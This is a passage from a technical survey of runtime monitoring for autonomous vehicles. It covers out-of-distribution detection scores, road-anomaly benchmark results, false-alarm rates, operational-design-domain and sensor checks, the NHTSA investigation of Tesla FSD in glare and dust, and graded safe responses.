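The armchair's logits are the car's with 4 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the two inputs identical probabilities. Energy also depends on the overall size of the logits, so it differs between them. Using energy to detect unfamiliar objects works only if those objects produce smaller logits, which is not guaranteed.

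Other scores use the features, the list of numbers from which the last layer calculates the logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features *f* lie from the average μ_c of the nearest known class, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction:

D²(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the features. Suppose cars have two uncorrelated features centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input at (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. An input at (0, 2) is closer in ordinary distance, but it is 4 standard deviations away, so it scores as far less familiar.

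This score treats each class as a single cloud of points. If the cars in the example really form two clumps, with front views near (−2, 0) and rear views near (2, 0), an input at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero although no training example resembles it. Nearest-neighbour distance compares the input with individual training examples *x_i* instead:

d(x) = min over i of ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖

For the input at (0, 0), this gives about 2. Comparing every input with the whole training set would be slow, so PixOOD, which de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) examine in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, condenses the features of each class into 1,000 representative points. For each class, it combines the distance to the nearest point with the class's logit, and it flags an image patch if no known class is a plausible match.

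Ensemble disagreement requires several separately trained networks. If *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and p_m is the output of network *m*, then

disagreement = H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m)

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that the entropy of several networks' average prediction cannot by itself distinguish an ambiguous but familiar input from an unfamiliar one. The disagreement between the networks can. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the networks' own entropies. Suppose two networks both give a blurred shape a 50 percent chance of being a car and a 50 percent chance of being a truck. The average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one network is certain of "car"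 and the other of "truck", the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. However, disagreement misses an object that every network mislabels in the same way, and networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes.

Reconstruction error compares the image with a copy that a second network draws from the first network's labels. For each pixel, the score is

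r = |x − x̂|

where x̂ is the redrawn value. If the first network labels a pale cushion as road, the copy shows tarmac. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a redrawn value of 0.40 against a real value of 0.75 gives an error of 0.35, while real tarmac might give 0.02. The extra steps make the method slow, and it can raise false alarms on complicated textures that the second network redraws badly.

### Objects, pixels and lidar points

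A single familiarity score for a whole image is of limited use to an autonomous vehicle because it doesn't show where an unfamiliar object is. A frame with forty familiar objects and one mattress is mostly familiar, but the vehicle still has to locate the mattress.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so engineers can score each box for unfamiliarity. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) identifies very few methods designed for this task, among them VOS, SIREN and SAFE. Scoring boxes also misses any object the detector doesn't box, such as a mattress it treats as part of the road.

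Semantic segmentation avoids this gap because every pixel gets a label and can also get a score. Many recent methods use Mask2Former, a network that proposes regions of the image and gives class probabilities for each. One of them, RbA (short for "rejected by all"), flags a pixel that no known class claims:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

Here q_k is the total support for class *k* at that pixel. A pixel with strong support for "road" alone scores close to −1, and a pixel with no support for any class scores close to 0.

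Lidar points are sparse, and most of them fall on common surfaces such as roads and buildings. Li, Xiang and colleagues give each known class a second logit that stands for "not this class". Their basic score is

S(x) = log(Σ over all logits of exp(z) / Σ over known-class logits of exp(z))

which grows as the "not" logits become larger. A further learned weight corrects for the imbalance between common and rare classes. To create unfamiliar training examples, they take patches of road in recorded scans and raise them into smooth, random bumps.

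### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods mainly on average precision (AP) and FPR95. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar pixels that the method flags. AP averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect method scores 100 percent. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

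Shoeb and colleagues compared older and newer methods on two sets of photographs of objects lying on roads. The obstacle track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow. Their version of LostAndFound has 1,043, taken in conditions closer to those in the training data.

| Method | Obstacle track: AP / FPR95 (%) | LostAndFound: AP / FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
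| Ensemble | 1.1 / 77.2 | 2.9 / 82.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| Reconstruction from labels | 37.7 / 4.7 | 57.1 / 8.8 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
| RbA, trained with outliers | 95.1 / 0.1 | 79.3 / 22.6 |

The methods run on different networks, so the scores alone do not explain these gaps. When Shoeb and colleagues computed softmax entropy, a close relative of maximum softmax, on a modern network, it reached an AP of 42.7 percent on the obstacle track. The largest logit gave the same result there, but on LostAndFound it reached 60.2 percent, against 36.9 for softmax entropy. *OoDDINO* (2025) places Mahalanobis distance between the old and new methods. On the LostAndFound part of another benchmark, Fishyscapes, it reports an AP of 56.6 percent for Mahalanobis distance, compared with 40.3 for maximum softmax and 93.1 for OoDDINO itself.

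Much of the recent improvement comes from outlier exposure, in which developers paste objects from general photo collections into road scenes and train the network to flag them. In the test by Shoeb and colleagues, this raised the AP of softmax entropy from 42.7 to 81.5 percent on the obstacle track, but made the network about 2 points worse at labelling ordinary scenes. It is also unclear how much a network trained this way learns about unfamiliar objects in general, rather than just the kinds pasted in.

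Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that such training teaches networks to look for foreign textures. A traffic cone in the middle of a lane is a hazard with a familiar texture. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects that belong in street scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised their AP on the RoadAnomaly benchmark from 92.1 to 94.1 percent. The modest gain suggests either that texture was a minor problem or that the benchmark has few familiar objects in the wrong place. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) instead uses a model trained on both images and text, and reports an AP 6.4 points higher than that of an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly, on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track.

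The next table lists the highest AP for each camera benchmark in Mu and colleagues' July 2026 comparison, and the lidar result of Li, Xiang and colleagues from April.

| Benchmark | Unfamiliar content | Method | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Unusual objects in web photographs | LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Objects placed on roads | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3 | 0.07 |
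| RoadAnomaly | Unusual dangers on roads | PixOOD | 96.4 | 4.3 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects added digitally | LARAD | 98.0 | 0.04 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Small objects placed on roads | PixOOD | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| STU (lidar) | Mostly objects placed on roads | Neural Distribution Prior | 61.3 | 3.3 |

Small differences between methods mean little, because reported scores for the same method can vary. Mu and colleagues list RbA at 91.8 percent on the obstacle track, while Shoeb and colleagues list it at 95.1. A method can also have a high AP despite a serious weakness. LR, one of the methods in the survey, has an AP of 83.7 percent on LostAndFound but an FPR95 of 100 percent, so it can catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar pixels only by flagging every familiar pixel as well.

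A larger problem is that the obstacle benchmarks score only the road area. De Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on LostAndFound and got an AP of 87.5 percent when they scored only the road. When they scored the whole frame, AP fell to 0.2 percent and FPR95 rose from 1.8 to 70.5 percent, because the method flagged so much beside and above the road. A car can discard most of those flags by ignoring everything outside the road area. But the road area often comes from another network, and if that network wrongly excludes an obstacle, the detector's flag for it is discarded.

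The same researchers got PixOOD to run at 75 frames a second on a computer suitable for vehicles, up from about 4, but with images only 640 pixels wide. They measured the 87.5 percent figure on images 2,048 pixels wide. On railway images, reducing the width from 896 to 640 pixels lowered AP from 46.8 to 39.5 percent, so a car may not achieve the published speed and accuracy at the same time.

Lidar results are lower but have improved quickly. In the STU benchmark, researchers staged 68 of the 70 sequences that contain unfamiliar objects. A typical object is less than a metre high and reflects fewer than 50 lidar points on average. The best of the original methods had an AP of 5.2 percent, and Li, Xiang and colleagues report more than ten times that. Their tables leave out the same group's earlier method, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which was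 also tested on STU.

The new method's results are less impressive when whole objects are counted. It located about 26 percent of the test objects accurately enough to count as detections, no more than a score based on the largest logit did. However, the published scores imply that about 40 percent of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 1 percent for the simpler score. The benchmark also covers only objects within 50 metres, while a car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 55 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly.

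### False alarms at ten frames a second

A detector with good test results can still raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Take a detector that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones, using a camera that records 10 frames a second. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In an hour, the camera records 36,000 frames, of which 3.6 are unfamiliar. The detector flags about 3.4 of these and about 1,800 ordinary ones, so the share of its flags that are correct is

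3.4 / (3.4 + 1,800) ≈ 0.2 percent.

In general, if *t* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of frames that are unfamiliar,

share correct = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

For half of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary frames.

FPR95 is measured per pixel, so the low values in the benchmarks do not show that any method has reached this level. If the road fills a quarter of a two-megapixel image, a rate of 0.07 percent averages 350 wrongly flagged pixels per image. That could mean a small false object in every frame or a large one in a few frames. The developer also has to set a threshold before driving, and Shoeb and colleagues note that there are rarely enough labelled examples of unfamiliar objects to choose it well.

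Tracking flags over time can remove some false ones. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Requiring three in a row before raising an alarm would then leave four or five false alarms an hour and delay a true alarm by 0.2 seconds.

But successive frames are not independent, because the same shadow or wet patch appears in many of them. Suppose that after one false flag, the next frame has a 90 percent chance of another. The 1,800 false flags an hour then come in about 180 runs, which average 10 frames each. Because 81 percent of these runs last at least three frames, the three-flag rule still leaves about 146 false alarms an hour.

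Unfamiliar frames also come in runs. If each unfamiliar object stays in view for two seconds, it appears in 20 frames, so 3.6 such frames an hour amount to one object every five and a half hours. In that time, the detector raises about 800 false alarms, even with the three-flag rule. Its misses may also be concentrated in particular objects. A detector that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames might flag 19 out of 20 objects every time they appear and miss the other one in all its frames, and tracking wouldn't recover the missed object.

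More elaborate tracking can check whether a flagged shape behaves like a solid object. As the car approaches, a box on the road stays in one place and grows in the image at a predictable rate, while a reflection usually doesn't. Dario and colleagues also describe a monitor that checks for labels that flip and objects that disappear between frames.

The car can discard more flags by checking whether they affect its driving. Mu and colleagues show two false alarms from their own method, one on a carriage and one on distant mountains, and only the carriage could be in the car's way. If nine in ten of the 146 hourly alarms lay far from the planned path, discarding them would leave about 15 an hour. That is still too many for emergency braking, though perhaps not for slowing slightly or saving a recording. A strict filter could also discard a flag on a deer beside the road, which may be in the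 lane two seconds later.

### Limits that apply to any detector

Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but no detector can work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Unless a detector flags everything, it accepts some inputs, and it will miss an unfamiliar source entirely if all the inputs from that source are among those it accepts.

A second limit applies when familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input. Let *P* be the distribution of familiar inputs, *Q* the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and *A* the set of inputs that the detector flags. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(A), so

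false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same set of inputs. If TV is 0.9, the two error rates must add up to at least 10 percent. A distant dark patch on the road might be a tar repair or a piece of tyre. If both produce the same pixels, no score computed from those pixels can distinguish them, although lidar might.

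Learning a detector from examples is even harder. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the "no free lunch" theorem (roughly, that no learning method does well on every problem) to this task. It also proves that a detector may be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Intuitively, a finite training set leaves gaps, and the data do not show which gaps belong to familiar inputs.

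In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proves further impossibility theorems but also finds conditions under which learning is possible, and argues that some assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. Driving may offer favourable conditions for some tasks. Solid objects on a road have height and edges, which narrows the search and may help explain the high benchmark scores. A detector built around those properties would probably not help with an unfamiliar hand signal.

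Li, Lu and colleagues make a more specific objection to scores based on classifiers. They took features from four networks trained on a large image collection and trained a linear classifier on them, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector has. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on those features, which may be slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images. In another test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced such similar features for dogs and cats that Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar.

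They also found that choosing the most useful features for one set of unfamiliar images improved detection of that set but could worsen detection of others. In their view, ensembles, outlier exposure and larger models do not solve the underlying problem. On the road benchmarks, outlier exposure can help a great deal, but mostly with objects that researchers thought of placing on a road. The more closely the unfamiliar objects that cars will meet resemble those in the benchmarks, the less the objection applies to driving.

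### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss perception errors and flag inputs that the car interprets correctly. For example, the car may misread an ordinary sign but recognise a bus repainted in an unfamiliar colour.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how often detecting unfamiliar inputs gives a different result from detecting a network's errors. They tested two networks on three collections of small images, each paired with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, for a total of 54 cases. Some unfamiliar images showed new classes. Others were familiar images with altered brightness, blur or larger pixels, or with small changes designed to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector.

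With new classes, this perfect detector typically still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network made those errors on familiar images. It missed more with the altered images. It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a moderate change in brightness reduced the network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent. A detector that flagged every brightened image would have rejected a correct answer about four times in five.

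Which of the six real monitors did best also depended on the goal. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the range found in training, was clearly the best at catching errors but not at catching unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues improved it slightly by removing the training images that the network had misclassified. The share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in the share of its flags that were correct.

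These experiments used small images and contained far more unfamiliar inputs than a car would normally meet. On the road, familiar inputs might account for nearly all errors. Suppose a perception model is wrong on 1 percent of familiar frames and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, it would make 9,999 errors on familiar inputs and 50 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only about 0.5 percent of the errors, and the model would have handled half of the flagged frames correctly.

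The detector is still useful because errors differ in how dangerous they are and how well developers understand them. Many errors on familiar frames may be brief or harmless, and developers can measure how often they occur with ordinary test data. A flag can indicate that this measured error rate may not apply, even when the model's output is correct.

Dario and colleagues treat detectors of unfamiliar inputs and detectors of model errors as complementary, alongside checks that the system is still within its operational design domain (ODD). Developers can also evaluate one monitor on both tasks, since labelled test images show which inputs are new and which outputs are wrong. For a car, they would also need to know which missed errors could have changed its path or speed, which neither the road-anomaly benchmarks nor the image tests by Guérin and colleagues measure.

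## Monitoring driving conditions, sensors and plans

An autonomous vehicle can fail on inputs that look familiar, so it needs more than a detector of unfamiliar inputs. It can also check whether the weather is within its design limits, whether its sensors still work properly and whether its planned path is safe. Runtime monitors are components that make these checks while the vehicle is driving.

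### What each kind of monitor can catch

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether conditions are within the domain, usually with fixed rules and data from additional sensors. In a car, it might detect fog thicker than the design allows. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares an input with the training data before the model processes it, and might flag an image with unusual colours. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal values or output for evidence of an error, and might detect that the network has misread an ordinary road sign.

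Under this scheme, most familiarity scores, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance, belong to out-of-model-scope monitoring because they use values from inside the model. An abnormal score could mean that the input is strange or that the model has misinterpreted an ordinary input.

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, so their figures do not apply directly to cars. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against set limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and number of edges, and flagged extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with the ranges recorded during correct detections. Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of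 2,212 test images.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Rejecting images at random would give about 20 percent in that column, so the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors on these images. Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with this many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

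The OOD monitor did better when the researchers corrupted the images. With medium defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42.1 percent of images, and the OOD monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught less than a quarter of the network's errors. The ODD monitor could not have detected the blur, because the aircraft's position had not changed.

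A different kind of blur, similar to looking through frosted glass, made the network wrong on 38.6 percent of images at medium strength, but the OOD monitor caught only about one in six of these errors. The blur probably left the four measured properties close to their usual values. A monitor this simple responds only to the kinds of change its designers chose to measure, and frost or dirt on a car's camera could cause a similar problem.

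### Building an ODD monitor

Software cannot check a condition such as "no dense fog" until engineers express it in measurable terms. For visibility, a reasonable requirement is that the car can stop within the distance it can see:

V ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

Here *V* is the visible distance, *v* the speed, *t* the time before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 metres to stop.

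Next, the car has to estimate *V*. It can record how far away it first detects mapped lane markings or signs, and how far along the road its lidar gets reflections from the surface. Weather stations and other cars in the fleet can report conditions further ahead. Reflective signs are a poor guide on their own because they are visible from further away than a pedestrian in dark clothing.

The estimate is uncertain, so the monitor should use a cautious value. If the best estimate is 100 metres with a standard error of 12, the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval is

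100 − 1.645 × 12 ≈ 80 metres.

Visibility is above the 75 metres the car needs to stop on the wet road, so it may continue at its present speed. On ice, with braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 169 metres, so visibility that is adequate on a wet road can be far too short on a frozen one. A system that checks fog and ice against separate limits could miss this, because each condition alone might be acceptable.

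The car also has to act before it reaches the limit. Suppose its design requires at least 50 metres of visibility, which by the same formula is enough for 20 m/s on a wet road. If *r* is the rate at which visibility is falling and *T* is the time the car needs to get off the road safely, the monitor should raise the alarm when

(V_low − 50) / r ≤ T

If the cautious estimate is 80 metres and falling by 1 metre per second, 30 seconds remain before it reaches 50 metres. A car that needs 40 seconds to reach a safe stopping place should have been warned 10 seconds earlier. The car must also start slowing within 5 seconds, when the estimate reaches the 75 metres it needs at its present speed.

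A car can enter a wall of dust in a second or two, too quickly for extrapolating a trend to help, so reports from further along the road are valuable. If the visibility estimate hovers around a limit, the alarm could switch on and off repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by making the alarm start when visibility falls below 80 metres, for example, but stop only when it rises above 100 metres.

Measurable limits are also useful during development. Dario and colleagues applied their landing limits to the training images, found that 36 percent were outside the ODD, and removed them before training the network. But many road conditions are hard to express as numbers. A monitor can easily check speed and location, but checking for "no police officer directing traffic" requires the car to recognise an officer, which is a perception task and also prone to error.

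### Blocked sensors and conflicting evidence

An ODD monitor depends on the car's sensors, so the car has to check those too. A dirty camera can still deliver images on time, so checks that examine the images are better than checks of timing alone. A smear on the lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. Glare drives many pixels to their maximum value, and fog lowers image contrast and produces lidar reflections close to the car.

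A detector may report no vehicles because the road is empty or because the camera cannot see it. The monitor therefore has to determine whether a vehicle would have been detected if there had been one. It can check for things that should be visible, such as the next lane marking on the map.

The car can also compare its sensors with one another. If two sensors measure the distance to the same vehicle, the difference between them relative to their normal errors is

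z = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

A camera might estimate the distance to an object as 65 metres, with a standard error of 5 metres, while a radar estimates it as 45 metres, with a standard error of 1 metre. The difference is 20 metres and its standard error is about 5.1 metres, so *z* is 20/5.1, or about 3.9. If both sensors were working and their errors were independent and normally distributed, a difference at least this large would occur in only about 1 in 10,000 comparisons.

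A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one if the same problem doesn't affect it too. Comparing images from cameras with overlapping views can reveal dirt or a loose mounting on one of them, but fog is likely to degrade them all.

The car can rely less on a doubtful sensor instead of switching it off. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained a separate model for each sensor to predict whether object detection from that sensor would succeed. Using these predictions to weight the sensors when combining them improved an existing object detection network by 4.6 percent. Reweighting only helps if another sensor can supply the missing information, and lidar and radar cannot supply the colour of a traffic light when glare hides it from the camera.

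*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) describes a method that compares the lane markings and landmarks a car perceives with those on its stored map. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain pieces of evidence, then estimates whether the car has left its ODD. It starts with failure probabilities from earlier testing.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Before checking the map, the monitor puts the chance of being outside the ODD at 1 percent. Lane markings fail to match the map 80 percent of the time outside the ODD and 5 percent inside it. After a mismatch, the probability becomes

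(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14 percent.

If landmarks fail to match the map 70 percent of the time outside the ODD and 2 percent of the time inside it, a landmark mismatch in addition to the marking mismatch raises the probability that the car has left its ODD to 85 percent. This assumes that the two mismatches are independent for a car inside its ODD. An error in the car's estimate of its own position breaks that assumption, because it shifts both the markings and the landmarks relative to the map. The monitor would then calculate an 85 percent probability that the car had left its ODD, even if the road were ordinary and the map correct.

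### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software concerns this kind of sensor self-check. FSD is supervised driver assistance, so a human must watch the road and take over when necessary. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" after it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The system is supposed to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

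The regulator opened its investigation in October 2024 and had identified nine crashes by March 2026. One was fatal and two others caused injuries. In the crashes they reviewed, investigators found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

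Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

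The regulator then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the investigation grew from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and that investigators were examining whether six more crashes were related.

In a letter dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed evidence by August 12 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The letter still refers to an "alleged defect", so NHTSA had not yet decided whether the system was defective.

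Much of the letter concerns delay. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. These intervals add up quickly. A car travelling at 30 m/s reaches a dust cloud 150 metres ahead in 5 seconds. If recognition takes 3 seconds and the alert another half second, the driver has 1.5 seconds left to understand the warning and respond. (The figures are invented, and the regulator has not published Tesla's.)

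In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. The agency also requests the thresholds that trigger alerts, counts of correct and false detections, and details of any changes made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Raising a threshold to avoid false alarms can delay or suppress genuine ones, though the letter does not establish that this happened in Tesla's cars.

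The nine crashes are good evidence that the system can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but they don't show how often it fails, because drives in which it gave a timely warning would not normally appear in crash reports. The count may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. The regulator has requested monthly FSD mileage, which would help show how common such crashes are, but the regulator would also need to know how many of those miles involved poor visibility.

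In a robotaxi, such a monitor would have to trigger a response by the car itself while there was still enough visibility for that response to work.

### Surprise, failing plans and path checks

A car can check its predictions simply by waiting a moment. If the prediction software gave an observed movement a probability *p*, the surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ p

If the software predicts an 80 percent chance that a cyclist will continue straight, and the cyclist does, the surprise is about 0.3 bits. If the cyclist instead makes a sudden turn that the software gave a 1 percent chance, the surprise is 6.6 bits. A single high value may only mean that somebody did something unusual, but a long run of high values suggests that the software has misunderstood the road user or the scene.

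Such a monitor might have helped in Phoenix, where two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup after mispredicting its motion. It could have detected the error by comparing the pickup's predicted and actual positions several times a second, provided the cars had the pickup in view for long enough.

Surprise works as a warning only if the predictions are reasonably specific. If a model always gives each of ten possible movements a 10 percent chance, the surprise is 3.3 bits whichever one occurs, and an alarm set at 6 bits never goes off. Surprise also rises only after the unexpected movement has begun, which may be too late to avoid a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 10 metres ahead.

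Another approach is to learn how a car behaves before it fails. Kuhn trained models on recorded sequences that ended in disengagements and on sequences of successful driving. A model using speed, steering angle and other measurements of the car's motion predicted failures with 78.8 percent accuracy. A second model, using the car's successive planned trajectories, reached 79.6 percent, and a third, using camera images, reached 85.1 percent. Combining all three gave 89.1 percent.

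The combined model predicted more than 86 percent of failures even seven seconds in advance, with a false-positive rate just below 15 percent. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in that time, enough to slow down or prepare for a stop. But disengagements are rare, so most alarms would be false at that false-positive rate, and an alarm alone would not justify stopping. The models also learned from failures that had ended in a disengagement. They may recognise a new kind of failure if it disturbs the car's motion or plans in a similar way, but a car driving smoothly towards floodwater might show no such disturbance.

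A path-validation layer checks a proposed trajectory before the car follows it. It can test whether the car is physically able to follow the path. The car's sideways acceleration on a curve is *v*²/*R*, where *v* is its speed and *R* is the curve's radius, so taking a curve with a 24-metre radius at 12 m/s requires 6 m/s². If the limit is 4 m/s², the layer rejects the path or requests one at no more than 9.8 m/s. The layer can also step through the path in short intervals, comparing the car's position with the predicted positions of other road users and checking speed limits and traffic signals.

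Waymo combines fixed limits in its validation layer with learned techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Engineers can verify a fixed acceleration limit exhaustively, but they would have to test a learned judgement about collision risk statistically. Waymo does not publish how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous paths it lets through.

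To avoid approving a path through something that perception missed, a more independent check could search the raw lidar data for solid surfaces in the path without classifying them. This could catch an armchair that the main network had labelled as road. It would be less useful for a flooded lane, where the hazard does not stick up from the road, or for a closed bridge that looks intact.

Strict limits can also reject the correct path in irregular conditions. A police officer may wave the car through a red light, or roadworks may send traffic across a solid line. If the validation layer treats every traffic rule as absolute, the car stays where it is. If the layer allows exceptions, the car has to recognise reliably when one applies, because a mistake could send it through a red light with cross traffic approaching.

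### Vision-language models as monitors

Some scenes are unusual only because they combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights to a repair depot. The perception model can recognise both lorries and traffic lights, so a detector that scores each pixel or object separately may flag nothing as unfamiliar. The car could still respond to the lights as if they were controlling traffic.

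A vision-language model can relate the objects to one another. Used as a monitor, it would receive a camera frame about once a second and a question such as "Does anything in this scene change how the car should drive?" Other software would convert the answer into a warning or a suggestion for the planner. In the lorry example, a useful answer would be that the lights are cargo and do not apply to traffic.

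Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to supply what the company calls semantic "hints" in situations far outside the driving system's usual training data. As of 2026, Waymo leaves control to faster networks because it considers vision-language models "too slow for real-time control" and weak in spatial awareness.

Waymo does not give the model's response time or how often its hints are correct, so readers cannot judge from its account how much safety the model adds. For example, if the car sends a frame every 3 seconds and each answer takes 2 seconds, it may wait up to 5 seconds for an answer about a new hazard. At 15 m/s, the car travels 75 metres in that time and needs another 37.5 metres to stop at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. With that delay, the model could help with a burning vehicle that comes into view 150 metres away, but not with a child who runs into the road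 30 metres ahead.

Running the model more often would shorten the wait but use more of the computing power that the car also needs for driving. Developers may be able to transfer some of the model's knowledge to a faster network. Waymo says it uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that run efficiently on board, though it does not say how much of the vision-language model's ability to interpret unusual scenes the smaller models retain.

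Accuracy may be a harder problem than speed. A vision-language model can give a fluent, plausible answer that is wrong, and its poor spatial awareness matters in scenes that are unusual because of how objects are arranged. Developers could test for this with pairs of images that show the same objects in different arrangements, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry and traffic lights above a junction with a lorry passing underneath. A model that warns about both is probably reacting to the objects rather than their arrangement, so its warning about the lorry's cargo would be right only by accident.

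## Choosing a safe response

A warning makes driving safer only if the car then responds well. A good response depends on the hazard, how certain the detection is, how much road is left and the surrounding traffic. Braking to a halt may be right on a quiet street but cause a pile-up on a freeway, and a car that pulls over has to cross whatever lies between it and the kerb.

### Responses from mild to severe

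Engineers can give the car a graded set of responses, so that a weak or early warning leads to a small change in its driving. The table lists six, roughly in order of how much they disrupt the trip and traffic.

| Response | Suitable case | What the car needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Thin fog, or an unclear shape far ahead | Working brakes | Faster traffic closes in from behind |
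| Widen margins | A wet road, or a cyclist the car tracks poorly | Free space around it | The car crowds somebody on the other side |
| Reroute | A flood or closure ahead | A turning before the hazard | The other road has the same problem |
| Ask for help | Roadworks with no obvious way round | A phone signal, and time to wait | The car waits in a bad place |
| Pull over | A failed sensor | A clear path to the kerb or shoulder | The car hits somebody on the way |
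| Stop in lane | A person ahead, or no safe path | Working brakes | A rear-end crash or a blocked road |

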